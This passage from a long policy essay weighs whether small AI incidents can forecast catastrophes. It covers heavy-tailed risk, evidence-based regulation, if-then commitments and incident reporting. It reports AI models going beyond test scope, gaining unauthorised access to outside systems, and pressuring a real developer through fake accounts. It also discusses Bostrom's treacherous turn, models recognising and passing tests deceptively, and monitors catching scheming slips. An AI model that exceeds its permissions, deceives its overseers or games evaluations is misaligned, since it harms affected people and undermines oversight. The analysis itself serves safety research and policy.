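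Extrapolating from small harms can also overestimate the risk of catastrophe. A ransomware gang needs a victim who can still pay, and it has reason to avoid damage that would bring a government's full attention. Extrapolating from such attacks assumes that the attackers would cause much greater harm if they could, but many would not.

Motives differ in the same way between poisonings and biological attacks. A poisoner can choose a victim, but someone who starts an epidemic may kill their own family and supporters. The number of poisonings is therefore a poor guide to how many people would start an epidemic.

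If AI gave ten more people who want mass destruction the skills to cause it, the number of incidents would hardly change, but the danger would rise greatly. Analysts could look for this rise by keeping separate records for attackers with different aims and by studying failed plots and threats. There is little evidence of this kind, and police and intelligence agencies keep much of it secret.

### Disasters that warnings prevent

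Extrapolating from a trend usually assumes that people will keep behaving as they did when the data were collected. But warnings can change their behavior, so a forecast that was reasonable when it was made may turn out to be too high.

Several developers and testers changed their practices in 2026. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed reinforcement learning, in which they train models by rewarding successful results, after a series of incidents involving misaligned behaviour. The UK AISI stopped giving models internet access as standard in its tests of cyber capabilities after one model's actions affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. A forecast that extended the trend from earlier incidents would have assumed that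 nobody made these changes.

People can adapt only if a smaller event comes first, and heavier tails make such a medium-sized warning less likely. Under a power law, the chance that the first event above $100 million also exceeds $1 billion is 10^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. That chance is 3% when α is 1.5, 18% when α is 0.74 (the value Henderson and colleagues found for cyber events with many victims), and 32% when α is 0.5.

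Defences may also stop small events without stopping large ones. A falling number of incidents is good evidence that people have adapted to the kinds of event they often see, but weaker evidence that they have adapted to kinds they have never seen.

A disaster that people prevented can be hard to tell apart from one that was never going to happen. Anyone whose forecast fails can say that the warning worked. That claim is credible only if someone can name the preventive measure, show that it was in place in time and explain how it would have reduced the harm. The response to the PHP flaws of October 2026 passes this test reasonably well. Forecasters can make such claims easier to judge by giving two estimates in advance, one assuming no new defences and one including the response they expect.

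### A hazard that may give no sign

Some hazards may not have a recognisable mild form. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from a 2014 book, Bostrom imagines years in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause occasional accidents through poor judgement. Better systems have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment. It behaves well, and better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

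In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts against people once it is strong enough to succeed. The trend that reassured researchers is real, but it stops applying once the AI no longer needs their approval.

An AI that later becomes dangerous may not be hiding anything at first. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. For years it can do this only by being helpful, so it is. Later it becomes capable enough to discover that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. An honesty test in the early years would not have revealed this plan, because the AI had not yet formed it.

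By Bayes's rule, good behaviour in tests is less reassuring the more likely a dangerous system is to pass them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is dangerous in this way, and testers find nothing wrong. If a dangerous system would pass the tests 95% of the time and a safe one always would, the chance of danger falls only to 4.8%. If a dangerous system would pass just 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%.

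If a dangerous system passes one test because it recognises that it is being tested, it will probably pass others for the same reason, so a hundred clean results may be little better evidence of safety than one. More tests would help if each gave an independent chance of exposing the problem. A dangerous system with a 5% chance of failing each test would then pass 100 in a row only 0.6% of the time.

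Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from the company's experience with earlier models, that severe, hidden misalignment running through its models is very unlikely. This is a form of the continuity assumption, applied across generations of AI. The report acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that they may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

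METR was unconvinced by much of this. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their training or the company's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

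If those methods would indicate a low risk whether the risk was low or high, their result should hardly change anyone's estimate. Limited capability is better evidence, because an AI that could not carry out a takeover is safe whatever its aims. But that evidence will not stay valid as models improve, and it depends on tests that a model might deliberately fail. The review was also limited, since it was fairly brief and based only on the company's internal version of the report.

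Even an agreed warning sign can be hard to recognise. METR also examined the danger that AI might speed up AI research, and had much wider access to Anthropic's data for this review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

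### Would a dangerous system slip early?

Critics of the treacherous turn can reply that an AI would probably become able to form a harmful plan before it could hide one flawlessly, so there should be a period in which it makes mistakes and people notice them.

Recent incidents support part of this reply. In nine of AISI's 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The system misbehaved visibly even though it could not take over anything.

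But noticing such behaviour takes considerable effort. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of records that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

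These incidents are good evidence that current models sometimes exceed their instructions, but weak evidence about what a model would do if it wanted to seize control. None of them shows an AI concealing a long-term plan. In all four cases the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up made this untrue. They might have behaved differently if they had known the targets were real.

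How many slips people should expect to detect depends on how often a scheming AI gives itself away and how often monitors notice, and nobody has measured either rate. Suppose the AI slips once in 100,000 conversations and monitors catch one slip in ten. A million conversations would produce one detected slip on average, with a 37% chance of none. If the AI slipped only once in ten million conversations, the chance of detecting nothing in the same million would be 99%.

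Training can also remove the slips without removing their cause. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies have made models safer or have taught them to do well on safety tests. AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising that they were being tested. If the models behaved better because they recognised the tests, the better results do not mean that they are safer.

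The reply therefore suggests that catastrophe is unlikely to come without any warning signs, at least with systems like today's. It gives less reason to think that people would interpret those signs correctly, because an early sign of treachery could look like an ordinary mistake. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which evhub (2025) adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, combines the two views, describing most current models as fairly well aligned but expressing great worry about future ones.

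Testers could learn more from methods that do not depend on a model's good behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches and where each falls short: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to expose bad behaviour. Researchers could also train a model to conceal a harmful aim and see how often auditors who have not been told about the aim discover it. This would give a rough estimate of the chance that a dangerous system passes, which is an input to Bayes's rule. A system that developed such an aim by itself might be harder to catch.

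### What survival can show

Nobody can find the extinction of their own species in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that past frequencies therefore understate the danger of events that could have wiped us out.

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. A huge volcanic eruption strikes half of them, and intelligent life survives on only a tenth of those. This leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high.

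If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, this ratio is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should place no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They thought the problem affected asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. Evidence from beyond Earth, such as surveys of asteroids or craters on the Moon, could help correct it.

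In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the record of past disasters doesn't need to be corrected for the fact that we survived. Survivors should expect a record with unusually few disasters, but their survival is also evidence that such disasters are rare, since life is more likely to last where they seldom happen. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency remains a fair guide when the record is long enough.

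The cancellation is easiest to see with a longer record. Suppose people have survived ten periods, with an eruption in one of them. This outcome is about 40 times as likely if the chance of an eruption in each period is one in 11 as it is if the chance is one in two. The chance of surviving that eruption multiplies both probabilities equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The factor of 5.5 describes how few eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know the true chance, not how far they should raise their estimate after looking at the record.

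Thomas also compares a historian on Earth with one on Mars, whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. Given the same records, they should reach the same estimate. Thomas expects some philosophers to object that this argument applies ordinary reasoning about chance without first considering how a disaster changes the number of people who could observe it. Still, the argument is persuasive, and it supports the bound on the risk of natural extinction that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated. Their data support an annual risk of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of one in 14,000. Thomas argues that their further adjustment for observation selection was unnecessary.

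The dispute has little bearing on engineered diseases or AI. Ćirković and colleagues accept that statistics from the distant past generally reveal little about dangers people create. The main difficulty is that the record of these dangers is short. Even a century without extinction would rule out only annual risks above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### Many small harms together

An exceedance curve treats each event separately, so it can miss a catastrophe that no single event causes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive route, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, causes the catastrophe. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

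Catastrophe could come from a single superintelligent AI that disrupts society through its access to almost every important system. It could also accumulate as many separate AI systems each damage one part of society and the damage interacts. For example, false stories might reduce trust in officials, so people ignore their instructions during a blackout and the blackout does more harm.

A record of events could miss this. Suppose frauds and false stories do ten units of damage to public trust every year, and institutions repair half of the existing damage annually. The total settles at 20 units. If institutions weaken and repair only a tenth each year, the total rises towards 100. The exceedance curve stays the same because the number and size of the harmful events have not changed.

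Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. By then, AI has spread manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights. A cyber attack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents governments from coordinating a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The "near-term" camp studies many of these conditions as present-day harms, so the accumulative view gives both camps a reason to care about the same problems.

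One objection is that societies have collapsed before, and humanity survived and recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

The story also relies on an enormous final shock. An attack that blacks out three continents would be a catastrophe by almost any definition, even in a healthy society. The accumulated harms might explain why people failed to recover, but the story does not show that those harms would turn a modest shock into a catastrophe.

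Critics can also object that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and calls for better monitoring and for simulations of how harms combine. That is a reasonable research programme, but it does not yet answer the objection, because there is no agreed measure of how much damage AI has done to a society's ability to recover. Climate scientists, by comparison, can measure the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air. Kasirzadeh also leaves the critical thresholds for future work.

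Recovery times might be a practical first thing to measure. If hospitals, markets or public trust took longer each time to recover from disruptions of similar size, this would suggest that resilience was falling, even if disruptions were no more frequent. Analysts would still need to separate the effects of AI from those of wars, recessions and underinvestment.

### How the failures affect the three hazards

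The failures apply very unevenly to biological misuse, cyber attack and persuasion. The first column shows whether an estimate that ignores the failure is usually too high or too low.

| Failure | Biological misuse | Cyber attack | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining spread (too low) | Severe. Poisonings and small outbreaks reveal little about a virus with an R above 1. | Moderate. Some malware spreads by itself, but only among systems it can infect. | Probably small. People were reluctant to share conspiracy theories that AI had promoted. |
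| Different actors (usually too low) | Severe. Most poisoners do not want an epidemic. | Severe. Most criminals want money rather than destruction. | Moderate. A fraudster and a government seeking to keep power have different aims. |
| Adaptation (too high) | Small. There are few minor attacks to prompt better defences. | Large. Defenders respond to attacks every day, although attackers adapt too. | Uncertain. Users may become wary, but the owner of a chatbot can change its approach. |
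| No recognisable mild form (too low) | Moderate. A secret weapons project may attract no attention before a release. | Moderate. A skilled intruder can wait inside a network without doing damage. | Severe if an AI is trying to influence its own supervisors, and smaller for public campaigns. |
| Observation selection (disputed) | Negligible for engineered diseases, which have a very short history. | Negligible. | Negligible. |
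| Accumulation (too low) | Small. The main fear is a single epidemic. | Moderate. Repeated attacks could weaken services that depend on one another. | Potentially severe. Shared beliefs could erode slowly, although an eight-week trial found no build-up. |

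## When policy should wait for evidence and when it should act first

Governments can wait for signs of danger before responding, or take precautions in advance. Waiting seems to suit continuum risks. The argument has three premises: these hazards give early signals, the signals help show how likely a catastrophe is, and governments can respond before one happens. If all three are true, governments can put off expensive measures until the signals justify them.

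Waiting for evidence can save a great deal of money, provided the precaution can still be in place in time. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion in losses from a danger that has a 5% chance of being real. Buying it now prevents an average of $5 billion in losses. If a test next year will settle whether the danger is real, and the precaution would still work if bought then, waiting prevents the same losses at an average cost of only $50 million, because the government buys the precaution only if the danger is real. But if the precaution takes 18 months to put in place and the danger arrives a year after the test, a government that waits loses the whole $5 billion of average protection.

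### Three premises and three hazards

Cyber attack comes closest to satisfying all three premises. Police and insurers record losses continually. Small data thefts have been a fair guide to larger ones, though not to sabotage intended to cause a blackout. Whether there is time to respond depends on what needs fixing. PHP's developers could protect much of the web with one set of repairs, but replacing weak equipment in thousands of water and power companies would take years.

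For biological misuse, the early evidence comes from laboratory trials and tests of AI systems, since nobody has recorded a small AI-assisted epidemic. This evidence helps us judge whether an attacker could make a virus, but hardly helps us estimate how many people would try. It also arrives slowly. By the time Active Site published its trial of novices, the models it had tested were out of date. And a virus that spreads well could cause a catastrophe the first time somebody released it, leaving no smaller attack to learn from.

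Persuasion experiments clearly show what AI can do in a conversation, but its effects on a whole electorate could be too small for polls to detect and still decide a close vote. Governments may have time to respond if shared beliefs erode over many years, but they would have almost none if the owner of a popular chatbot gave it a hidden political instruction a few weeks before an election.

The case for waiting is therefore good for everyday cyber crime but poor for engineered viruses, because even a perfect warning about a virus would help little if the defence took longer to build than the weapon.

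### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". It says that a government that acts on weak evidence may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The report drew on advice from more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations.

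Rules based on computing power show the danger of acting early. Some governments apply extra requirements only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them use more computing power when answering, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than lawmakers expected.

Waiting is also less useful if the evidence doesn't improve. Developers keep much of what they know private, and their best internal systems are often ahead of anything outsiders can study. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so it is harder to test them reliably before release. Bengio and colleagues add that AI capabilities improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Evidence about one generation of models can be out of date before a legislature finishes debating it.

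### Calls for evidence and their critics

People with very different politics have asked for AI policy to follow evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems, before they depart from existing rules. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

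Supporters of the strongest version of this position want governments to help produce evidence faster by encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more, tracking harm afterwards and protecting independent researchers who probe models for flaws. They also favour defences that would be worth having without AI, such as more secure software and closer control of the materials for biological weapons. A high standard of evidence does not have to mean waiting for casualties, since economic policymakers routinely act on forecasts, even though health regulators rely heavily on randomised trials. Supporters worry that without a high standard, a government will spend its limited money and political support on the wrong danger.

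Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so a government that follows it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily detect a model's openly prejudiced statements, for instance, but have more trouble with subtle associations. And AI companies fund or conduct much of the research that regulators would rely on.

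A high standard of proof works worst for unprecedented dangers, since there can be no record of harm before the first disaster. Casper and colleagues compare this with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. Those successes made it easier to neglect safety warnings before the tenth launch.

Their other historical cases concern industries that used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, wrote that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised California's AI bill for emphasising hypothetical risks, and they invite readers to guess which is which.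 They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company deny the dangers of smoking but later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The tobacco case is a good warning about industry motives, but it gives less support to acting without evidence. By 1965 researchers already had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry's strategy was to dispute it. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI-assisted epidemics. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair assessment of early action would include feared dangers that never materialised. Many supporters of evidence-based policy accept the lesson about tobacco and fossil fuels and see it as a reason to make companies disclose what they know.

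### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that limited understanding of a risk can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. Registering a harmless model takes some of a company's time, but without registration a government may not know that a dangerous model exists.

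They list 15 such rules. Among other things, governments could set up research institutes, require developers to register their most advanced models, order independent risk assessments, protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents. By their count, the EU had adopted nine of the 15 in full and five in part by February 2025. The United States had only one in place nationally, its AI Safety Institute, although California has since passed SB 53.

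Process rules have drawbacks beyond paperwork if they produce documents that nobody has time to read, or if a detailed account of a company's security leaks to intruders. To reduce the risk from leaks, Casper and colleagues ask only for general information about security. Some companies also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that it may, but say this would happen because the evidence had persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

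The two sides therefore agree about a good deal. Bommasani and co-authors also called for a registry, model evaluations, monitoring and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues complain mainly that these proposals gave regulators no particular role. Both accept that a lack of evidence can count against the most restrictive rules. The two sides still disagree about who should have to prove what. If a model might help someone make a dangerous virus, regulators could require the developer to show that it is safe enough, or they could allow its release until somebody shows that it is dangerous. When the evidence is inconclusive, these approaches lead to opposite decisions.

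### If-then commitments

One way to act on evidence without waiting for a disaster is to decide in advance how to respond to a given result. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop such "if-then commitments" in 2023, explained them in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Under these commitments, if a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay developing or releasing the model until they are ready.

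Karnofsky's main example is a model whose advice could give an attacker a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The attacker is an educated person with no relevant expertise and moderate amounts of time and money (perhaps six months and $50,000). The developer could release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both should not even keep the model.

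Researchers cannot run the ideal test, which would give such people the AI and ask them to make the weapon. They have to use harmless substitutes, as in Active Site's laboratory trial, or much easier tests such as written questions. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the dangerous level, but a good result is harder to interpret.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can support the same commitment, because it requires protections as soon as a dangerous capability appears and little more than testing if none ever does. Companies can also use the commitment to plan which safeguards they will need and by when.

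But Karnofsky warned that if-then commitments are poorly suited to some risks, especially those that build up through many fairly small incidents. They work better for the risk of a biological weapon, because a company may be able to link that risk to a specific capability, than for a slow loss of shared beliefs. They are therefore most useful where there is little record of everyday harm to learn from.

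### Where the company frameworks stand

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The frameworks differ in how firmly they bind a company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 policies and finds that eight include conditions for halting development.

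In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its own safety policy. Anthropic (2026) explains that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Longer studies did not settle the question, because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the results were too uncertain to make a strong case. It also concluded that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest planned protections alone.

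Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. Semafor reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it better for the company to back away from its commitments openly than break them silently, but said the new approach relies on arguments that seem reasonable to the company itself. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it considers that appropriate.

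The original policy did have some success. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build filters against biological and chemical misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. Anthropic could address that danger by itself with a manageable burden. The policy was weaker when a commitment became burdensome and competitors had not made the same one. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed for this situation by leaving room to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune reported. Such a clause protects a careful company from losing its position, but it also lets one careless competitor weaken everyone's commitments.

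### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger can work exactly as planned and still be too late. The response time is the time between noticing a signal and having an effective measure in place, and capability keeps growing throughout it. If growth is steady, the trigger has to be no higher than

dangerous level × 2^(−response time ÷ doubling time)

The table gives the highest safe trigger, as a share of the dangerous level, for AISI's earlier and later estimates of how fast cyber capability doubles.

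| Response time | Capability doubles every 8 months | Capability doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 86% |
| 6 months | 59% | 41% |
| 18 months | 21% (about 1/5) | 7% (about 1/14) |
| 36 months | 4% (about 1/23) | 0.5% (about 1/200) |

Suppose a government decides that the danger begins when AI can reliably carry out attacks that would take an expert 20 hours, roughly the length of AISI's simulated network attack. If the government needs 18 months to respond, and the length of task AI can handle doubles every eight months, it would have to start when AI can reliably do tasks of about four hours. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it would have to start at less than an hour and a half. Claude Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's problems rated at eight hours or more, so the government should already have started in either case.

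The gap between tests adds to the delay. A company that tests its models every six months may notice a new capability almost six months late. If its response takes 18 months, it would have to lower its trigger to about one eighth of the dangerous level at the slower rate of growth, and one thirty-fourth at the faster rate. But more frequent tests can be less careful, and Anthropic extended its interval from three months to six in 2024 to avoid rushing them. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin its policy called for, because it could not reliably predict how much margin remained.

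A very low trigger has the opposite problem. It would set off a costly response to models that are far from dangerous, and if progress then stopped, that response would have been unnecessary. When the response is slow and progress is fast, waiting for a trigger is almost the same as acting first. The calculation also assumes smooth growth, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both of AISI's trends. A sudden jump could take capability from below the trigger to the dangerous level between two tests.

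Governments can reduce false alarms by attaching light measures to low thresholds and more burdensome ones to high thresholds. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* moved in this direction in April 2026 by adding "Tracked Capability Levels", at which the company begins assessing and reducing a risk before the model reaches a critical level.

Shortening the response time helps even more. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, cutting the response time from 18 months to six raises the highest safe trigger from 7% to 41% of the dangerous level. A legislature could do this by passing a law in advance and delaying its strictest measures until a test produces an agreed result. In the meantime, the government could hire and train inspectors, and companies would know what to prepare for.

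### A trigger goes off

OpenAI's response to its Astra model is a rare example of a trigger in use. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. It said it would slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading laboratory has committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

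OpenAI tightened its controls before it had proof that Astra met the threshold, because it could not show that the model was below it. Several developers had done the same for biological risk in 2025. OpenAI's response also followed the breach of Hugging Face by other OpenAI models. The company paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

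The company's response took weeks, which is fast compared with legislation. But the trigger had no safety margin, because Astra already had the dangerous capability when the trigger went off. That may be acceptable for a company that can restrict access to its own model, but such a trigger is much less useful to a hospital or water company that will eventually face attackers with similar tools. If open-weight models trail Astra by four to seven months, the lag AISI found between GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models, attackers could have comparable tools between January and April 2027. A government that began an 18-month response in September 2026 would finish about a year too late.

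OpenAI also decided for itself whether the trigger had been met and whether its safeguards were good enough. It may have judged both correctly, but it had a commercial interest in the answers.

### Do small disasters produce good policy?

A small disaster might persuade a government to act when test results don't, and this has sometimes worked well. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The deaths had a clear cause, and the law covered other dangerous drugs too.

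Nuclear power is a less encouraging case. Operators had fewer incidents after Chernobyl, but evidence from Sornette and colleagues suggests they became no better at stopping small ones from growing. A disaster can therefore lead to fewer incidents without much reducing the proportion that become severe.

Smoking killed far more people than either, but one at a time and often decades after they started. No single event forced legislators to act, which made it easier for the tobacco industry to dispute that smoking caused the deaths. Harms from persuasion could be similarly hard to address through policy, since people may never agree that a particular lost election or failed public health campaign was AI's fault.

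People have also acted before a disaster. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how researchers predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, which motivated people to look for it. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals responsible, well before most of the harm that scientists feared had happened. The ozone case is probably the best model for policy on biological misuse, because the prediction came from an understood mechanism and researchers could check it. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody can measure the intentions of every potential attacker the way instruments measure ozone.

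The breach of Hugging Face has been the clearest test so far for AI. Members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026, soon after the breach, according to Rep. Lieu's office. A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how laboratories thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Companies changed their practices within weeks because the incident exposed weaknesses in systems they controlled.

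Whether the incident leads to good public policy will depend partly on how broadly lawmakers interpret it. If they respond only to what happened, the government will be better prepared for a repeat than for a catastrophe with a different cause. For example, the power to switch off a system might help with a model that escapes its test environment, but it would do nothing about a criminal running an open-weight model on a private computer.

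Relying on small disasters as warnings also assumes that one will come before a large one. That becomes less likely as the tail gets heavier, and it is especially doubtful for an engineered virus that spreads by itself.

### What current rules collect

Better reporting could let officials learn from incidents before they become disasters. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition focuses on grave harms and serious deception. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control that causes injury. It might still qualify if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. An incident can therefore be important enough to change several companies' practices even though the law doesn't clearly require them to report it.

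The EU asks for more, including incident reports, internal risk assessments and reports on how models are used after release, according to Casper and colleagues. It also has a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. But the reports the EU requires still go to separate authorities, which makes them hard to combine.

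Companies have a reason to avoid creating this evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, because opponents can use the documents in court. They cite a case against the carmaker Ford in which internal warnings counted against the company. Under voluntary reporting, firms therefore benefit from investigating less. A legal duty to investigate and keep records reduces that advantage, especially if outsiders can check the records.

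Outside checks are becoming more common. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for secure access, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors who work on site can look for incidents that a company failed to recognise and so would not disclose under a reporting law.

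The White House has asked for something similar across the industry. In an accord signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The accord is voluntary, and auditors may hesitate to criticise the companies that pay them.

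Audits also take time. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was published in October 2026 but concerned the risk in July. If cyber capability doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow by more than half in those three months. It would grow by only about 8% in the 15 days California allows for reporting. Most of the delay comes after a report is filed, while officials decide what it means, find the legal authority to act, and persuade or compel companies to comply. Faster reporting will do little to prevent a catastrophe unless governments settle more of these matters in advance.

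## Dividing effort between present harms and catastrophes

After a government has set its triggers and reporting rules, it still has to split a limited budget between everyday harms and possible catastrophes. It helps to know which of the two accounts for most of the expected harm, and that depends on the tail exponent α.

Under a power law, events in each severity band are ten times as harmful as those in the band below but 10^α times rarer, so the band accounts for 10^(1−α) times as much expected harm. The table applies this to six bands, for example from $1 million to $1 trillion.

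| α | Expected harm compared with the band below | Share in the lowest band | Share in the highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 2 times | 1.6% | 51% |
| 1.0 | the same | 17% | 17% |
| 1.5 | about 0.3 times | 68% | 0.2% |

When α is 0.7, the highest band holds half of the expected harm but only about one event in 4,000. With 100 events a year across all six bands, an event in the highest band would happen about once every 40 years. Most estimates of α for cyber attacks lie between 0.5 and 0.9, so most of the expected harm is in the highest bands if the power law continues that far.

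Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe a similar pattern for deliberate biological attacks. Per century, they expect about 100 attacks that kill up to ten people each, ten that kill 100 to 1,000, and one that kills 10,000 to 100,000. At each step, attacks become ten times rarer and about 100 times deadlier (equivalent to an α of 0.5), so the expected toll rises tenfold. They infer that a typical person is far more likely to die in a rare, catastrophic attack than in a small, common one, although the historical records behind these figures are sparse.

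### What the next unit of effort prevents

Priorities should depend on how much harm the next unit of effort would prevent, not on total expected harm alone, because no budget can eliminate a whole category of harm. A vast danger that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a smaller one with a cheap remedy.

Suppose expected cyber losses are $1 billion a year across the six bands, and a government can choose between two programmes that cost the same. One gets organisations to install software fixes sooner ("patching") and cuts losses in every band by 5%. The other is a plan for restoring electricity and water after a major attack. It cuts losses in the highest band by 20% but has no effect on the lower bands.

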